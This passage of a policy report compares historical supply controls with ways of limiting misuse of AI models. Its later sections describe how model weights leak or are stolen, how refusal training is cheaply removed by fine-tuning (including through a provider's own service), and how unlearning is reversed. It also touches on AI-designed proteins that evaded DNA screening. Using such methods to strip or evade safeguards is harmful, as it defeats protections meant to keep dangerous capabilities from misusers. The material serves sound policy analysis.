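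Later laws restricted the sale of ordinary medicines that contain precursors. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that had introduced these laws with states that had not yet done so, and found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied stricter laws that required a prescription and concluded that such laws can close small laboratories but are unlikely to have much effect on drug use, because production may move elsewhere.

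These laws controlled access to the medicines to limit methamphetamine production. They constrained people who cooked small amounts at home much more than organised producers, who had other sources. Methamphetamine in the United States was again more than 90% pure by 2025, according to testimony before the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025).

Precursor controls have worked better in some other cases. Researchers have evaluated 37 controls in 26 studies and judged 14 effective, with benefits lasting from months to seven years. Most of those that failed targeted chemicals that producers did not use, focused on small operations, or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes.

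### CFCs: a ban on spray cans and a limit on production

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and industrial cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States responded in 1978 by banning CFCs in most spray cans, with exceptions such as medical inhalers.

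The United States restricted the use of CFCs in spray cans but left their production legal. American companies quickly found other propellants, and most of that use disappeared. However, companies could keep making CFCs for every other purpose, and many countries still allowed them in spray cans. World production fell for a few years, then recovered during the 1980s as demand grew for refrigeration, foam and solvents.

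The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited CFCs themselves by capping each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The consumption cap also limited countries that had no CFC factories. Later amendments replaced the original cuts with a phase-out by 1996 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones, apart from small exemptions. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it and set up a fund to help poorer members convert their factories. Reported production fell almost to zero.

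The comparison favours the production control, but the two measures differed in other ways. The spray-can ban applied in one country, while the treaty eventually covered the whole world. By the time governments agreed on a full phase-out, scientists had also discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and chemical companies had developed replacements. A worldwide ban on all uses might have achieved much the same result, but it would have been harder to enforce because inspectors would have had to check many makers of refrigerators and foam instead of a few chemical companies.

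Even this treaty did not stop production completely. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, but the researchers thought leaks were unlikely to explain the increase and suspected new production. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. After China tightened enforcement, global emissions returned to about their earlier level by 2019.

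The CFC-11 violation lasted for years before anyone outside the trade confirmed it. But scientists could detect it without entering a factory, because CFC-11 that escapes mixes into the atmosphere and stays there for decades. They could then narrow down the region the emissions came from, and a government had the power to close the plants.

### Fissile material: a chokepoint that weakened

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The general principles of the weapon have long been public, and the nuclear expert Matthew Bunn says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* that getting the material is the hard part. Governments therefore restrict both the production of fissile material and access to existing stocks. They limit exports of enrichment technology, guard the material they have, and let inspectors measure it at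 civilian sites.

Early uranium enrichment was such a large undertaking that few countries could attempt it and none could easily hide it. It used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, according to an article by the physicist R. Scott Kemp that the blogger Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. This changed with the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium using far less power and space. Kemp estimated that by 2014 a small centrifuge plant might cost as little as $20 million.

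Almost from the beginning, the United States tried to keep centrifuge technology from spreading. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* traces the policy to 1954, when American officials learned that Brazil was looking for the technology in West Germany. From 1960 the United States had an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge work secret. This secrecy did not prevent the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan from stealing the technology, which later reached Iran and North Korea.

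Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that supply controls would have weakened even without theft. After studying centrifuge development in 20 countries and once-secret British and American assessments, he concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with very limited technical resources and staff. The technology had hardly changed, but the countries' industrial abilities had grown.

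Centrifuge plants are also hard to detect, and a country that makes the parts itself has fewer imports that others can track. Researchers who studied North Korea's nuclear programme told MIT News that American intelligence had relied largely on counting the country's imports.

Kemp's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than his title might suggest. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, so it had lasted for decades. He also said that a state still has to be able to run a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed to do. A terrorist group would probably find this even harder, so stealing or buying existing material may remain its only realistic route, which makes guarding that material valuable even if export controls no longer stop governments.

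Most countries that developed centrifuges never built a nuclear weapon. Kemp attributes this to security ties, economic interests and the stigma of nuclear weapons, and he would focus on states' motives rather than their access to technology. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 about which of the two to focus on, and that Kemp's article is unlikely to settle the question. Diplomacy might also persuade a rival government not to publish a dangerous AI model, but it is much less likely to persuade a criminal or a terrorist not to use one.

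### The features that decided the outcomes

In the pesticide and CFC cases, limits on supply worked better than limits on access or use. In Colombia, seizing shipments and destroying laboratories worked better than attacking crops. Five features of the goods and their markets explain most of the difference, and the table compares three of them.

| Control | Who had to comply every day | Substitutes that weakened it | How easily authorities could detect a breach |
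|---|---|---|---|
| Locked pesticide boxes | Thousands of households | None needed, because the product was still at home | Poorly |
| Pesticide bans | Importers and sellers | Few; other products were less deadly | Fairly well |
| Smaller paracetamol packs | Manufacturers and shops | Repeat purchases | Fairly well in shops |
| Coca eradication | Tens of thousands of growers | New fields, higher yields, other countries | Well, by satellite |
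| Cocaine interdiction | Traffickers and laboratory owners | New routes and countries | Poorly |
| Methamphetamine precursor controls | Chemical suppliers | New suppliers | Poorly once suppliers moved |
| CFC phase-out | Chemical companies | Illegal production | Well, after a delay |
| Limits on enrichment technology | Exporters and governments | Centrifuges made at home | Poorly |

The number of producers matters because a control can fail at each one. A few chemical companies could phase out CFCs under government supervision, while about 160,000 Colombian households depended on coca in 2008. But there are sometimes fewer points to control after production. A cocaine shipment combines the output of many fields, so seizing it can reduce supply more than destroying any one of them. Similarly, every request to a hosted AI model passes through the provider, which can restrict access until it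 publishes the weights.

Substitutes matter for legitimate users as well as misusers. Pesticide bans succeeded partly because farmers had good replacements, while people in suicidal crisis were left with less deadly products. In the cocaine trade, production in other fields and countries could replace what the government destroyed. Controlling an AI capability is most attractive when legitimate users can do without that capability and misusers can't easily get an equivalent. Hacking meets these conditions poorly, because defenders want the same capability and rival developers may soon offer it.

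Detection is useful only if someone can act on it. Satellites show coca fields clearly, but growers replant them faster than the government can remove them. Scientists needed years to establish that somebody was making CFC-11 again, but the authorities could then stop most of the production. A delay of several years would be far too long for a hazard that can cause a catastrophe in a single use, however effective the response.

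Whether **people use the good up** also matters. Misusers of pesticides and drugs need a new supply each time, so a ban can become more effective as old stocks run out, and a stolen kilogram supplies only a limited number of people. Inspectors can likewise weigh fissile material and notice when some is missing. But Khan could copy a centrifuge design without leaving its owners any less of it. Model weights can be copied in the same way, so interdiction and guarded stocks would lose the advantages that physical scarcity gave them.

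The last feature is **who has to comply every day**. The pesticide boxes required thousands of families to keep using a lock, in homes that might include the person the lock was meant to stop. The pack limit gave most of that work to manufacturers and shops, and the ban gave it to importers and sellers. An open-weight model's safeguards are more like the boxes, because the user can remove them, while a hosted model's filters are more like the pack limit, because the provider applies them to everyone.

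## Evidence from copyable goods and screened transactions: hacking tools, encryption, DNA orders and shell companies

Hacking software and encryption programs are closer to model weights than pesticides, cocaine or fissile material are, because they can be copied instead of being made and moved batch by batch. Orders for synthetic DNA and sales of anonymous companies resemble hosted models, because control depends on sellers checking their customers.

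### Cobalt Strike: vetted buyers and cracked copies

Cobalt Strike is a program that security teams use to test their own organisation's defences by simulating a break-in. Its main component, Beacon, gives the tester remote control of a computer once its user opens a phishing link or attachment. Criminals can use Beacon in the same way to steal data or install ransomware.

Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, vets buyers before selling them a licence, but criminals avoided the vetting by getting hold of older versions, removing the licence checks and trading these "cracked" copies on illegal markets. Britain's National Crime Agency says the copies have been the "go-to" intrusion tool for cybercriminals since the mid-2010s. The legal product came with free training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the cracked copies. State-sponsored groups also used Cobalt Strike,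 according to SecurityWeek.

In April 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information, began a joint legal and technical campaign against the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, a court order let them notify internet providers and computer emergency teams, who help take the criminals' servers offline. The campaign could target these servers because criminals need them to control infected computers. A criminal who loses a server loses contact with the victims' computers but still has the program.

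Police forces joined in on a larger scale in June 2024. They and their private partners targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and within a week 593 instances (86%) were offline.

In 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% over two years. It also said that the average time from detecting a copy to taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The 80% is the vendor's own figure, published without a starting number or a method. The count includes only copies that Fortra and its partners could see, so it would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their servers better. Fortra says that criminals now abuse the program far less often, but it doesn't count attacks. The Record nevertheless reported the 80% in its headline as a fall in malicious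 use.

Fortra doesn't discuss whether attackers switched to other tools, though alternatives were available. Microsoft had reported in August 2022, before the campaign began, that criminal and state groups were adopting Sliver, a free open-source program with a similar purpose. Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, also vetted its buyers, but cracked copies of it were circulating by the autumn of 2022. Nobody has shown how much of the fall in Cobalt Strike copies came from attackers switching to these programs. Companies that investigate break-ins could help settle this by publishing the share of attacks that used each tool, along with the total number of attacks.

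Even so, the campaign probably made life harder for unskilled criminals, who had relied on a familiar tool with good instructions. Vetting may still protect the newest version for a while, since Fortra keeps changing the program to prevent cracking and says the copies in circulation are old. An open-weight AI model would be harder to suppress because its user can run it on a private machine that accepts no outside connections, so investigators would have no server to find.

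### Encryption: a border around code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it, but Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. The policy therefore restricted access by location, mainly to keep foreign communications readable by American intelligence agencies.

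Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. Software companies could usually get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, searched through them for eight days on about 120 computers and read a message encrypted with the export version.

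Strong encryption had left the country long before that. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people soon spread it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, which was legal because the export rules did not cover books.

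The controls did delay strong encryption for people who weren't looking for it. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s the American software sold abroad came with weak keys. Anyone with a reason to hide something could download PGP. The intelligence gained from everyone else's messages is still mostly secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay did more good than harm. The weak keys were still a security risk in 2015, when researchers found that many web servers accepted them and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

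By the end of the decade the policy had few defenders outside the security agencies. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. That year a federal appeals court ruled that source code was protected speech, but later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. It also let programmers publish open-source encryption code after notifying the government.

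The lag was therefore close to zero almost from the start for determined users abroad, but lasted most of the decade for ordinary users. That is a poor result for a policy meant to stop terrorists, who are likely to look for the better tool, though it would be a better result against opportunists.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts similar problems if the United States tries to keep open-weight models from particular countries. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and foreigners could still steal the model or get it through an intermediary. The controls would also do little about misuse at home. The article instead proposes assessing each model and giving the riskiest ones, such as a model that could help design biological weapons, only to vetted researchers. This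 would in effect replace restrictions by country with a decision about whether to publish each model at all.

### DNA orders: a gate after the design

The genetic sequence of a dangerous virus is also information, and many such sequences are already public, but a sequence does no harm until somebody makes the physical material. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse an order. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes these companies as a checkpoint where biological designs often become physical reality.

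When a DNA synthesis company receives an order, it compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks legitimate, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. An industry consortium has a common protocol for screening both sequences and customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The check is the same whether the customer used a hosted AI model, a stolen one or a textbook.

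AI can weaken DNA order screening, however. A team led by Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used open-source protein-design software to design altered versions of dangerous proteins, and the screening programs in use at the time could not detect them reliably (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025). The team worked only in computer simulation, so the results don't establish how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

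The team then helped patch the screening programs, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their function. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says it took ten months to develop the patch and distribute it to DNA companies around the world. Horvitz expects people to find further gaps. Restricting access to the design software would have been useless by then, because anyone could already download it, but the companies could still improve their screening. But ten months is a long time if design tools improve every few months, and the patch helps only at companies that screen their orders.

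Tests of the companies have been less encouraging. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 providers orders that should have raised an alarm, and 36 filled them. The *Science* study examined how well the software recognises a threat, while the MIT test also depended on whether a company used such software and acted on the result. A law can do more to make companies screen orders and act on the results than to improve the software's ability to recognise threats.

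### Who has to screen DNA orders

The United States has changed its rules several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement tied to federal research funding under President Biden, which an order from President Trump overrode in 2025. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological security.)

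Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and programs with mock attacks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

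The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A machine must block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. This puts the control inside the equipment, as some proposals would do for AI chips.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would widen the requirement, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one that covers every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that about 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China, so customers could send their orders abroad. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid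 synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that many foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty if access to the American market depends on it. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also pursuing their own efforts.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that by 2030 they want more than 80% of DNA companies and makers of benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target refers only to the companies that screen, then even if both targets were met, only about 72% of all companies would stop a dangerous order. A misuser who picked one company at random would have a 28% chance of getting through, and one who could try five independently would have an 81% chance.

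Protection therefore depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. If a refused customer can try elsewhere, the weakest companies determine how much protection the public gets. If the first refusal leads to a visit from the police, the misuser's chance of success stays near 28%. The new American policy moves towards the second arrangement by requiring screening programs to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to withhold information that would let a misuser work out which providers are lax.

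### Shell companies: asking thousands of sellers

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Most are legal and harmless. Because criminals use them to hide money, international rules require that the authorities be able to find out who controls each one. Firms that sell shell companies must therefore ask customers for identification, a duty usually called "know your customer".

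In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether sellers of shell companies obeyed the rules on identifying customers. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries. Each email asked for a confidential company and what documents the consultant would need to provide. The researchers did not buy any companies. They randomly assigned different versions of the email to find out which details changed the sellers' behaviour.

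Of the sellers who replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The table gives the share of all emails, including unanswered ones, that led a seller to offer a company without asking for any identification.

| What the email contained | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary request from a low-risk country | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| A mention of the international rule | 9.0% | 9.8% |
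| A mention of penalties | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | Not tested |

Telling sellers about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it was not the main problem. Mentioning penalties helped significantly only in the United States, where the email named the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. Signs of corruption did not make sellers more careful. Signs of terrorist financing reduced the number of anonymous offers, but largely because fewer sellers replied. Among international sellers who did reply, 13% still offered the supposed terrorist financier a company without identification, compared with 16% for the ordinary customer. Offering extra money reduced the share of sellers who asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%.

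Firms that left emails unanswered might have been politely refusing. To check, the researchers sent a harmless question to the firms that had never replied. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence was not due to caution.

When a seller refused, the fictitious customers only had to email another one. If each seller has a chance q of agreeing and the answers are independent, the probability that at least one of n sellers agrees is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Across the international sample q was 8.4%, which gives a 65% chance after 12 emails and a 99% chance after 50. If each seller were half as likely to agree, a customer would need to send about twice as many emails for the same chance of success. A rule that most sellers follow can therefore still fail almost completely if a misuser needs only one seller who doesn't follow it.

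Identification rules worked in some places. Customers had to approach about 25 sellers in tax havens to get an anonymous company, compared with 12 in other developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No seller in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without identification. Findley and colleagues report that several countries that regulate sellers had near-perfect records, and they recommend licensing sellers, auditing them and punishing violations. Many jurisdictions, including the United States at the time, did not regulate sellers.

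A repeat of the experiment in 2020–21 found no improvement, although governments had tightened the law in the meantime and several had opened public registers of company owners. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of emails led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% in its count of the first round. The two groups of sellers differed, so the small increase may not reflect a real change. The British register, which listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, as an owner, accepted entries without proof.

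### Know your customer for AI

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 against broad rules that would make AI companies identify and monitor their customers. It disputes most of the assumptions behind such rules, including that a company can recognise risky work. Cato objects that a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang may make the same request, and that the criminal will lie if the company asks about its purpose. It therefore expects the checks to sort customers more by how candid they are than by whether they are criminals.

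Another assumption is that the information leads to enforcement. American banks have to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Cato cites figures for one year in which the system cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about one for every 100,000 reports. The comparison probably makes the system look worse than it is, since other agencies also use the reports and nobody can count the criminals who were deterred. But AI companies that faced penalties for missing a dangerous customer would have a similar incentive to report every doubtful case.

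Cato also objects that the records would be dangerous, because a thief could learn where the weak points are from a log of which companies are testing which systems. Researchers who knew the government might read their questions could move to open-weight or foreign models, where no American company would see what they asked. Criminals could do the same, or split a task among several accounts, much as people split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a bank report.

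Supporters of customer checks can reply that frontier models have far fewer sellers than shell companies do. Findley and colleagues found 1,785 sellers of shell companies in the United States alone through internet searches. If only three companies hosted a dangerous capability and each wrongly accepted 8.4% of misusers, a misuser who tried all three would get in about 23% of the time, compared with 99% for 50 sellers. A regulator could also audit three companies closely. And a host sees what customers do after admitting them, whereas the seller of a shell company may never hear from the buyer again.

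This reply is convincing only while few companies host the model. Even then, a misuser can apply to the same company repeatedly under new names, and resellers give them more places to try. Once a developer publishes the weights, any cloud company can offer the model, and the market starts to resemble the one for shell companies. Customer checks on AI therefore require either private weights or rules that also bind the companies hosting open-weight models.

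How much the two sides disagree depends on how widely the checks would apply. Cato accepts them when a developer gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems, which is how the trusted access schemes for AI models began. Its objections are stronger against a rule covering all "cyber-related" work, which would include routine software maintenance. Limiting the checks to a few capabilities, such as writing working exploits, would spare most customers from them and produce fewer useless reports.

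### After the file has been copied

Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and the spread of PGP abroad are evidence against any plan that lets many people hold a file but expects to control who has it. Vetting and export licences constrained the people who dealt with the original supplier, but one copy outside that group was enough to start a second supply. A developer that sends model weights to hundreds of approved organisations would run the same risk. If it instead hosts the model and gives those organisations accounts, it can cancel an account later, and a stolen password doesn't give the thief a permanent copy.

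If the weights escape, the protection that remains depends on the capability. Someone can use a stolen model to learn how to make a biological weapon, but if they need synthetic DNA, they still have to get it made. In the worked example at the start, a theft after two months raised the number of misusers with the capability to 34. If all of them needed to order DNA, and screening stopped 72% with no second attempts, about 10 would get it. Screening would stop the same share if the developer had published the weights on the first day, and it would still help after a rival caught up.

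Hacking has no equivalent step, because the attack is entirely software. Defenders can take down the attacker's servers, as they did with Cobalt Strike, but the attacker can rent others within days. Someone using a stolen hacking model would therefore face fewer obstacles to harming victims than someone using a stolen biology model, and the main obstacle would be patched software.

Relying on DNA screening alone would still be unsafe. In the earlier example, 50 people each had a 5% chance of getting through, which gave a 92% chance that at least one would succeed. Stopping 72% of them at the laboratory stage would reduce that only to about 51%. Some biological attacks also don't require ordered DNA. Screening is more useful as a second barrier behind a well-guarded model, where few misusers reach it.

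## Whether limits on AI access hold: copying, fine-tuning and false identities

DNA screening works best as a second barrier behind a model that few misusers can reach, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how well developers keep misusers out. Someone may steal a hosted model's weights, get the model to answer requests it should refuse, or use an account they have no right to. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the main remaining obstacle to misuse is the refusals its developer trained into it.

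### What a thief gets

The largest weights files take up terabytes, but a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", because people can copy and share the weights indefinitely. The same applies to stolen weights if the thief posts them online.

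*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a model's weights are an attractive target for theft. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to reproduce such a model would need that kind of money, along with the data and the expertise. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (how the numbers fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, so $1,000 would pay for about 150 million words.

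Someone who steals a model still needs suitable chips to run it, and the hardware for a large model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That would stop most opportunists from running a stolen frontier model at home, but a criminal group that can rent chips by the hour could still run it and sell access to everybody else.

Someone who steals a model escapes the host's filters, logs and power to cut people off, so the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, points out that developers keep internal research versions that lack even this safeguard, and sometimes train versions to be as dangerous as possible to measure the worst case. The essay argues that these versions need stronger security than the models the public uses, which seems right, since a thief would have no safeguards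 to remove.

### Two early leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the files online, and Meta could not get them back. RAND counts this as a definite case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and a leak from the French company Mistral as a possible second case. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak in January 2024.

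In both cases the file seems to have come from someone who had received it legitimately, rather than from a break-in at the developer. Vetting recipients therefore failed as it did for Cobalt Strike, where one copy outside the approved group was enough to defeat it. The leaks are little evidence about harm, because neither model could help a serious attacker much, but they show how quickly a restriction can end once outsiders hold the file.

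### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, logins with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
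| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | All the measures of the lower levels, and stricter ones |

The hardware limit in SL4 works because the file is large. If only one megabit a second can leave the machine, a terabyte takes about three months to copy, which gives the owner time to notice. The same link could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. That is enough for several hundred customers at once but far too little for a service with millions, so a model with very few users is much easier to guard than a popular one.

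SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. This is a serious omission given the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

The levels rank attackers by ability, not by the harm a theft would cause. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, while a disgruntled employee might post it for everyone, as somebody did with LLaMA. In the worked example at the start, theft was so damaging because the thief spread the weights freely. A company worried mainly about opportunists should therefore care most about reaching SL3. SL4 and SL5 matter more if it fears that a hostile state will steal the model for its own use.

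RAND's experts rated how likely a single operation was to succeed, but the overall risk of theft grows with the number of attempts. If each serious attempt had a 2% chance of success (an invented figure) and a company faced five in six months, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%. In the worked example, a theft risk of about 8% added as many expected cases as six months of leakage.

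### How laboratories measure up

Twelve developers have published safety policies that cover the security of their model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. However, outsiders have few ways to check whether the companies follow these policies.

The available assessments are informal, and none is an audit, but they all put frontier companies well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges the companies to be broadly at SL3, which isn't designed to stop states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A later RAND report on protecting AI know-how says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. RAND listed measures for SL5 in 2024, and *SL5 Standard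 for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard that applies that level to AI data centres.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic with some progress toward SL4, including limits on how fast data can leave its network, although the network, rather than the hardware, enforces those limits.

Several incidents in 2026 involved other parts of the companies' security. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. His lawyer says the allegations are out of character. Prosecutors charged him under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. OpenAI has no indication so far that he improperly accessed model weights, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises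 a Vox article. The Lebanon24 article also reports that a start-up's founders got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours, and that ethical hackers took 72 hours to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts.

Former OpenAI employees say they began warning the company's leaders about weak security before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one person told NDTV that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

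These incidents are a poor guide to how secure the weights are, because a company can guard one file far more tightly than its conversations. RAND makes the same distinction in its later report. Weights can sit on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A rival that steals weights has a model ready to use, whereas know-how mainly helps it train its own.

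### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No leading developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of one of its hosted frontier models. Alper says in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, autumn 2026) that few cases of weight theft by malicious actors are known, but there are many reports of Chinese companies training on American models' answers. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt.

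The lack of public reports of theft is decent evidence that opportunists haven't gained from stealing model weights so far, but poor evidence about states. If someone had posted the weights of a leading hosted model for anyone to download, people would almost certainly have noticed. A state, however, could already have a copy of a frontier model. RAND says that the most advanced hacking groups usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of operations they knew of by the best-resourced states never became public.

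### Removing refusals from a downloaded model

Training a model to refuse changes how it responds to certain requests but leaves most of what it knows in place. Somebody can therefore undo this training by changing the model's behaviour back, without having to teach it any chemistry or programming. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

The classic figure for the cost of removing a model's safeguards comes from the 2023 experiment on Llama 2, which used less than $200 of computing. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on Chinese AI models. It says a user could strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, for "a few thousand dollars". The committees want American companies to rely less on Chinese models, so they have a motive to stress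 the danger. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, a criminal group could afford it.

Only one person has to pay to remove a model's refusals if they share the result. If that person spends $3,000 and 1,000 people download the modified model, the cost averages $3 per download.

Some users remove safeguards without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes weakened a model's safety training, and they warn that standard tests often miss the change. Toh and Jain conclude that testing a model before release gives a developer little information about the versions other people make from it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, too many for anyone to test by hand.

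Toh and Jain also mention an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its provider's own fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that the protections stay in place if customers can retrain the model. But the provider can detect such an attempt and withdraw the altered version, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

Licences don't reliably prevent misuse of open-weight models. They can influence a company that has lawyers and assets, but they do little to deter criminals. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

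### Can developers make safeguards harder to remove?

Researchers have tried to build open-weight models that resist such changes. One approach, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that other researchers reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. A second approach suppresses particular concepts inside the model, but people who know how to fine-tune can often undo that too.

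Bengio and colleagues conclude that protections for open-weight models remain immature. They consider filtering the training data more robust, which fits the results of *Deep Ignorance*. But filtering does little to prevent the use of models for hacking.

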